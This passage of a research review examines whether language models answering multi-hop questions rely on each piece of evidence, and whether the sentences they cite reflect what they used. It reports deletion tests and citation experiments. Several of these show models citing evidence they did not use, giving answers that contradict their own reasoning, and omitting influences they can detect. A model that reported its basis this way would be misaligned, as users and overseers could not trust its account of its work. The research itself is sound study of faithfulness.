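Suppose a model correctly answers a two-hop question and a four-hop question, and in each case only one deletion makes the answer wrong. The scores are $1/2$ and $1/4$, so the BNR is $(0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375$. Pooling all six deletions would give $2/6 = 0.333$. The formula averages within each question first so that longer chains don't count more.

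The rate ignores questions that the model originally got wrong. A model could therefore have a BNR of 100% while answering very few questions correctly, so the rate needs to appear next to the model's accuracy. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent. The control deletes about the same amount of text from non-gold passages.

| Dataset | BNR | Correct, full text | Correct, control | Correct, one hop removed |
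|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On the three standard datasets, between 73% and 83% of deletions left a correct answer correct. The last two datasets contain false chains of evidence meant to prevent shortcuts, but more than half of the deletions there also left a correct answer correct.

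On MuSiQue, 97 to 98% of correct answers stayed correct after the control deletions, compared with 73 to 76% after deletions of gold evidence, so losing text in general isn't what makes the answers wrong. The control also roughly indicates the noise, since two or three answers in a hundred changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

These results don't establish that HotpotQA has more shortcuts than MuSiQue, because the deletions differed. Tao and colleagues deleted a whole gold paragraph in MuSiQue, but only the gold sentences from one article in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the Beecham question, for example, removing the gold sentences about *Into the Badlands* would leave the sentence about its third season. The remaining text may repeat or hint at what is missing, which would lower the rate.

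These deletions also remove all of an article's gold sentences at once. The rate for deleting single sentences would presumably be even lower, because some of them, like sentence 1 of the Beecham example, are hardly needed.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions so that answering them would require every hop. Their method, REALHOP, first replaces the people and things in the question, evidence and answer with invented ones. For example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and the manuscript and museum linked to him also get new names. A model therefore can't have learned in training where the manuscript of Evan Hale's son is displayed. The original passages stay in the text as background, but they use the old names.

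For some hops, the method also splits the evidence into facts that support the answer only when combined. It replaces the sentence placing the manuscript in the museum with two sentences, one giving the manuscript's entry number in an exhibition catalogue and the other giving the venue for that entry.

The method then adds competing paths. Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, on display at the Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on display at the West Museum. A model that only looks for a museum now finds two, and only the family relation distinguishes them. Earlier adversarial work such as *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* also added documents designed to mislead, but reported how far accuracy fell. Min and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that a fall in accuracy doesn't establish that the evidence has become necessary.

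On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5% of them correctly from the full text. The rise was just as large on the questions a model answered correctly in both versions, so it doesn't come from comparing different sets of questions. About two thirds of the wrong answers on the full text were the end of a planned competing path. Human checkers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. The other two had a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing.

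A smaller experiment with 73 questions separates the effects of the changes. The figures are again averages for the three models, in percent.

| Version of the questions | Correct, full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with loosely matched competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with closely matched competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
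| The same, with both kinds | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The answers in the second row are invented names, so no model could have memorised them, yet correct answers stayed correct after 42% of the deletions. The likely reason is one that Min and colleagues found in 2019. If the text mentions only one invented museum, a model can guess it without knowing who wrote what. Competing paths remove most of these guesses.

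The difference of about 35 points between the first two rows cannot be attributed to memory alone. With new names, the question no longer matched any background passage that repeated the original evidence, and splitting the evidence may also have had an effect.

The method produced similar results on two other sources. Questions in FRAMES link to several Wikipedia articles but don't have annotated steps. On 81 of these questions, BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%. The starting figures were low partly because the deletions removed only a quoted passage from a long article. On 216 questions built into documents of up to 575,000 tokens, BNR was 96.5–98.1%, but the three models answered only 27–41% of these questions correctly, so the rate covers a minority of them.

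Long documents from existing benchmarks seem to contain a lot of spare evidence. Tao and colleagues removed a random fifth of the text from LongBench v2 questions, three times for each question. If every correct answer depended on a single spot in the text, each would have a $0.8^3 = 51\%$ chance of staying correct through all three removals. Between 75 and 82% of correct answers stayed correct.

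### What a surviving answer leaves open

Suppose a model answers Bergen when given both Maren sentences, and still answers Bergen when the sentence naming Ida Maren as the architect is removed. The model may never have used that sentence, or it may have used it the first time and answered from memory the second time. The BNR counts the sentence as unnecessary in both cases, even though the original answer depended on it in the second. Tao and colleagues concede that their rate measures whether an answer stays the same, not whether the model used the hop internally.

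Mueller discusses this problem as preemption, where one cause produces the effect but another would produce it if the first were missing. Researchers have found preemption inside language models, where some components take over when others stop working.

Models can certainly answer some questions from memory. *LastingBench* (2025) reports that leading language models answered up to 41% of HotpotQA questions and 35% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions without any text. For MuSiQue, four Qwen models scored only 7 to 12%. These figures understate how much memory can help after a sentence is deleted, because the model then has to recall only the missing fact rather than every fact in the chain. For example, one MuSiQue question asks for the currency used where Billy Giles died. A model may never have learned where he died, but if the text still gives Belfast as the place, the model can easily supply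 the currency.

Some evidence also suggests that memory acts as a reserve. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) studied ATLAS, a model that retrieves documents before answering. When both the documents and its memory could supply the answer, ATLAS relied more on the documents. Because ATLAS is a single, older model, this result makes the reserve explanation plausible for the models in the REALHOP tests but doesn't confirm it.

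The instructions in those tests also encouraged guessing, since the models had to give only the answer and had no way to reply that evidence was missing. Even a reader who had used every sentence would have to make a best guess after a deletion, and if the guess was correct, the answer would count as having survived. Similarly, students in Min and colleagues' study lost only about five points when a gold paragraph was missing, but this does not show that the students given all ten paragraphs ignored it.

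A low BNR is therefore strong evidence about a dataset but much weaker evidence about a model's reasoning. It shows that a correct answer to one of these questions doesn't prove the model followed the chain, but it can't show that the model took a shortcut when given the full text. The DiRe test has the same limitation, and Trivedi and colleagues note that it unfairly penalises a model that already knows one of the facts but still connects them correctly.

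More conditions help to separate the explanations. *XHotpotQA* (2026) proposes running each two-hop question with both gold paragraphs, with only the bridge paragraph $b$, with only the answer paragraph $t$, and with neither. The gain from the complete chain is

$$G = M(b, t) - \max\{M(b),\, M(t),\, M(\varnothing)\},$$

where $M$ is the model's score under each condition. Suppose a model scores 0.90 with both paragraphs, 0.25 with the bridge paragraph, 0.80 with the answer paragraph and 0.20 with neither. The gain is only 0.10. The low score with neither rules out simple recall of the answer, and the score of 0.80 shows that the answer paragraph alone is nearly enough. Even a large gain wouldn't prove faithful internal reasoning, as *XHotpotQA* acknowledges, since it shows that both paragraphs helped but not how.

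### Asking for the intermediate answer

Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and ask a system about each reasoning step separately. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions and had people check the sub-questions.

A system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective, and it correctly answered 1999. When asked to name the film, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably matched the band's name to the nearest date.

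Three leading systems missed at least one sub-question in 49.8 to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly, if any difference in wording counts as a miss. If close matches are accepted, the published results still imply rates of 38 to 49%.

A missed sub-question is some evidence that the system didn't work through the steps. But a sub-question is a new input, and the systems had trained on questions of a different kind, so a system that fails to name the film when asked may still have used information about the film in its original answer.

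Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested this directly by combining sub-questions with a measure of how much each document contributed. They took questions from Tang and colleagues and from MuSiQue, and discarded any that their models could answer with a gold document missing. Every gold document was therefore necessary, by a deletion test, for the remaining questions. They then translated the questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the two hops could be in different languages.

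Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often got the first sub-question wrong even on this filtered set. The table shows the share of correctly answered two-hop questions where it got the first sub-question wrong and the second right.

| Language of the question | Documents in the same language | At least one document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 12% |
| French | 19% | 23% |
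| Russian | 12% | 15% |
| Arabic | 10% | 25% |
| Chinese | 16% | 33% |

To measure each document's contribution, the researchers deleted its tokens and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the English questions where the model missed the first sub-question, the first document still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined contribution. Its share was usually higher than when the model got every step right. Adding distractors on similar topics also hurt these answers more than adding unrelated ones, which suggests that the model was using the first document's content.

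Because the two shares always add up to 100%, a share of one third doesn't show how large the effect was in absolute terms. Some sub-questions may also have been counted as missed because the model replied in the wrong language, a mistake that Gemma made more often with Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions when the documents were in other languages. Still, the filter and the contributions both suggest that a model can depend on a document without being able to state the fact that the document was supposed to supply.

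Conversely, Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the two-hop questions it got wrong. When it was given the sub-questions one at a time and then asked for the final answer, its average F1 on these failures rose from 7.2 to 39.8. It could find both facts but often failed to combine them unless it was taken through the steps.

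## When a language model cites its own supporting sentences, does it report what it used?

A language model such as Gemma can also name the sentences that support its answer, if the prompt asks for them. It reads the whole text, writes an answer and lists some sentences, so the output can look exactly like that of a select-then-predict model. The two differ in what the answer can depend on. Let $x$ be the question with the full text, $z$ a set of sentences and $y$ the answer:

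$$\text{select, then predict:}\quad p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z)$$

$$\text{answer, then cite:}\quad p(y \mid x)\, p(z \mid x, y)$$

$$\text{cite, then answer:}\quad p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

In a select-then-predict model, unselected text can affect the answer $y$ only by affecting which sentences $z$ are selected. A model that answers and then cites has already generated $y$ when it picks the sentences. If it cites first, the citations can influence the answer, but the model can still use every other sentence in the text.

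### From copied passages to sentence numbers

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, to write its answer, then the word "explanation", then supporting passages copied from the input. On MultiRC, the version with 11 billion parameters scored a token F1 of 76.9 against the gold rationales, while the researchers' own annotations scored 51.8. The model had probably learned the habits of the dataset's annotators, and the researchers don't conclude that it explains better than they do. They also warn that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation instead of describing how it reached its answer.

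A model that copies text word by word can also make copying errors. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) numbered the input sentences and trained T5 to output the numbers, so that a program could look up the original sentences. On FEVER, this raised the citations' token F1 from 71.0 to 83.3, while answer accuracy barely changed (92.8% before, 92.7% after).

Training can teach a model to cite sentences that didn't supply its answer. To prepare their model for ERASER, Lakhotia and colleagues first trained it on other datasets, including HotpotQA, and turned each HotpotQA question into one training example per supporting article. For the Beecham question, the model would have to output March 19, 2017 from the article on the actress alone, which is unlikely to contain the date, and cite the gold sentences there. If the date is missing, the example rewards the model for citing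 text that can't have supplied the answer. However, they describe their rationales as supporting evidence produced after the prediction to help users check it, not as the basis for it.

Later language models could cite sources without special training. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that Gao, Yen and colleagues prompted such models with examples of cited answers in 2023, and that their benchmark, ALCE, scores a citation by whether the cited passages entail the statement. This scoring needs no gold rationale, but like a gold rationale, it concerns only the text and the answer, not what the model used.

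### Three tests of one citation

Suppose a model answers the Beecham question with March 19, 2017 and cites sentences 1, 2, 4 and 6. An evaluator could ask three things about the citation:

- Do the cited sentences support the answer? They do, since they lead from the actress to the series and from the series to the date.
- Do they match the gold rationale? They match it exactly.
- Did the answer depend on them? The output alone can't settle this.

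The table shows how three invented models might answer if someone edited the text. All three give the same answer and citation when the text is unedited.

| Edit to the text | Model that follows both hops | Model that looks for "second season" | Model that remembers the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | March 19, 2017 | March 19, 2017 | March 19, 2017 |
| Sentence 6 gives the date as April 2, 2017 | April 2, 2017 | April 2, 2017 | March 19, 2017 |
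| Sentence 2 names a series that the text doesn't describe | Can't tell | March 19, 2017 | March 19, 2017 |

The model that looks for "second season" depends on sentence 6 but not on sentence 2, so a single citation list can mix sentences that affected the answer with others that didn't. An evaluator therefore has to test dependence for each sentence, or at least for each hop.

Many models answer even when the decisive facts are missing. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models the same questions with and without the key information. Unlike the models in the REALHOP deletion tests, these could reply that they didn't know. On multi-hop questions without the key information, Llama 3.3 70B still answered 37.2% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 38.8%. Qwen3.6 27B answered 41.3% of the time normally and 79.1% when it reasoned in writing first. These figures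 include wrong answers, and they don't show what the models relied on when the evidence was present.

### Planting a phrase

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this, and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answered from memory and then searched for any document that mentions Berlin, it might happen to cite the first one. That citation would be correct but unfaithful. The researchers call this post-rationalization.

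They looked for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model received questions people had typed into Google, each with five retrieved passages. It normally predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them.

The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70% of the new answers, and they counted how often the model now cited the altered document for it.

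| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases where the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but never cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase at the end of a document is poor evidence, so Command R+ seems to have chosen many citations by matching words. Up to 57% of the planted phrases attracted a citation. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which goes too far, because they didn't measure how many ordinary citations the model made up afterwards. "Emperor penguin" at the end of an article about large penguins is also fairly close to an answer, and the model may have used it the second time. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change what the model relies on. They tested only Command R+ and call for work on more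 models.

### Removing sentences at random

A developer can also find out which sentences affect a model's answer without using the model's own citations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences that cause a model to make a statement, whether or not those sentences support it.

Their method deletes a random set of sentences and records the probability that the model would still give its original response. It repeats this with other random sets, then fits a simple formula to the results:

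$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still in the text and 0 if not, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original response, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

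Random deletion handles repeated evidence better than deleting one sentence at a time. The table uses the invented probabilities from the earlier comparison of two pairs of sentences. A reader needs both Maren sentences, while either Crawford sentence is enough on its own. The weights are the best fit to all the combinations of keeping or deleting the two sentences in a pair, without LASSO's adjustment.

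| | Maren sentences | Crawford sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability with only one | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Probability with neither | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Fall when one sentence is deleted | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Fitted weight of each sentence | 1.65 | 1.47 |

Deleting either Crawford sentence alone barely changes the probability, but both have high fitted weights. These weights are almost as high as those of the Maren sentences, so they don't show whether the model needs both sentences or just one. A formula that adds up separate contributions has no term for interactions between sentences, which limits its use for multi-hop questions.

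Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on HotpotQA and two other datasets. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's response at least as much as deleting those ranked highest by attention, gradients or similarity in meaning. As with LIME, this test favours ContextCite because the method is itself built on deletions. Llama 3 8B also judged the correctness of its own HotpotQA answers better when it received only the top-ranked sentences than when it received the full text.

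Their main experiments don't compare these sentences with the ones the models would have cited themselves. Such a comparison could reveal cited sentences with a weight of zero, which may be post-rationalizations, and uncited sentences with large weights, which influenced the answer without the reader knowing.

### The same question with an English explanation

Changing the prompt can change what a model cites even when its accuracy stays about the same. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B classify texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model gave a label, copied the evidence from the input and wrote an explanation, either in the input's language or in English. The tasks were e-SNLI, FEVER and hate speech detection, not multi-hop question answering.

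The researchers then masked the copied evidence, or masked everything else, and checked whether the label changed. They define "sufficiency" as the share of labels that stay the same when only the evidence is visible, so higher is better, unlike in ERASER. The results for Qwen2.5 on Hindi texts are typical in direction, though larger than most.

| | e-SNLI, explained in Hindi | e-SNLI, explained in English | FEVER, explained in Hindi | FEVER, explained in English |
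|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales (F1) | 41.7 | 46.7 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| Label changed when the evidence was masked | 71.9% | 46.1% | 57.9% | 10.1% |
| Label unchanged with only the evidence | 25.3% | 38.7% | 33.4% | 61.2% |

In all 24 combinations of task, language and model, asking for the explanation in English made the cited evidence less necessary for the label but more often sufficient for it. Overlap with human rationales rose in 16 of the 24. In one example, the premise is that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella. When explaining in Hindi, the model cited the rain and the umbrella, and masking both changed its label. When explaining in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that did not change the label.

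Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations read well but come with evidence that matters less to the decision. On FEVER, the share of Hindi labels that stayed the same after masking the evidence rose from 42.1% to 89.9%, and the share that stayed the same after masking everything else also rose. This pattern could also come from a model that changed its label less often after any masking, even if it cited exactly the same words. Masking random words in both conditions would help distinguish the two possibilities.

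### Reasons that point to missing text

Sometimes a model bases its answer on something the text lacks, so there is no sentence to cite. Rastogi tested this by supplying the missing fact. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the film whose director died last. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length had no effect.

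Most of the evidence is less clear. In 387 cases with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the models chose the edited option more often when the edit added the fact they had called missing than when it added an irrelevant sentence (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options instead of four. About 32% of the specific reasons were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing.

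### Training for citations that a judge can check

Since the design doesn't tie the answer to the citations, developers have tried to do it by training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on multi-hop questions with a method called CRAFT. The model first writes a plan, then lists the documents it will use, reasons with citations to them, and answers. It earns rewards for the correct format, the exact correct answer and the right documents. The document reward is 1 for exactly the gold set, 0.5 for any partial match and 0 for none. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, adds a reward based on four yes-or-no checks:

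- The reasoning follows the plan.
- The reasoning cites only documents on the list.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited documents support the claims.

Liu and colleagues call the judge's overall verdict "faithfulness". The table gives it as the share of outputs that passed, next to answer F1.

| Model | MuSiQue answers | MuSiQue passed | HotpotQA answers | HotpotQA passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
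| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 48.0 | 58.5% | 71.6 | 83.3% |
| The same, after supervised training | 41.8 | 51.2% | 71.3 | 83.4% |
| The same, after CRAFT | 63.0 | 83.9% | 78.9 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | 68.4 | 83.4% | 80.2 | 96.4% |

Training for auditable citations didn't reduce accuracy here, except in the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Its answer F1 on HotpotQA fell from 5.6 to 2.3. The same judge apparently supplied both the training reward and the final score, so some of the gain may come from the models learning what the judge accepts.

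None of the four checks measures dependence in the sense of the Beecham table, because none changes the text. A model that has memorized the answer could still list the right documents, write a sound chain of reasoning and earn the full reward. CRAFT makes an output easier to audit, but its "faithfulness" is closer to what ALCE measures than to what Wallat and colleagues mean by the word.

### Good citations for every step and the wrong answer

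Checks of individual citations can also miss errors that are visible in the model's output. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly cited sentences showing that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, and that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

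After removing questions whose evidence didn't establish the answer, the researchers had people examine 2,598 responses from Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3 8B to questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In 145 responses, every step was sound but the reasoning as a whole failed. In 69 of these, as in the film example, the reasoning established the correct answer but the model gave a different one. In another 51, the model pursued a different question, and in the other 25 it stopped too early.

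Three existing tools that compare claims with evidence caught at most 11.0% of the 145 cases when set to pass at least 95% of reliable responses. They caught up to 40.8% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. A separate judge, given only the reasoning and the answer, checked whether the reasoning led to the answer and caught 56.5% of the 69 cases like the film example. Citation scores such as ALCE's would need a similar check to work well on chains of reasoning.

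The 69 cases are also evidence about whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, because the answer didn't follow from the conclusion it had just written. They are just 2.7% of all responses, but readers can spot this kind of failure only when the reasoning and the answer disagree.

Chu and colleagues' remedy comes closer to training dependence itself. They edit a piece of evidence and train the model to change the first step that relies on it. They also pair changed reasoning with a changed answer. With this training, an average of 6.2% of responses across three models and three datasets were sound in every step but insufficient overall, the lowest rate among the training methods they compared.

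### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, directly reward models for disclosing what influenced their answers. They insert a word or a hint into a question and observe whether the model's answer changes. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the inserted word is "secretly". The explanation should mention this word if it changes the model's account of Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit.

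Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to disclose what influenced their answers. Over about 2,000 examples, they measured the correlation between whether part of the input influenced an answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect disclosure. With inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The insertions changed the answer in half of the examples. If Llama also mentioned them half the time, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that its explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion in 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

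Another version of the training taught the models only to predict, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned this about as well (0.54 and 0.55), but still left the insertion out when asked to justify an answer. At least at this size, then, a model can have usable information about what influenced it and not report it.

Llama's training on inserted words carried over only weakly to hints about what a user believes (0.18), and Qwen's didn't carry over. The training relied on records of what had influenced each model before it began. Cheah and colleagues note that some of the improvement may come from the models' answers shifting towards those records rather than from better disclosure.

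No one in this study cited sentences, but the reward could easily be adapted so that a model earns it for citing a sentence only if deleting that sentence changes the answer. On the concert hall question, this would encourage the model to cite both Maren sentences. On the claim about Joan Crawford's marriages, the reward would teach the model to cite neither sentence, because deleting either one does not change the answer.
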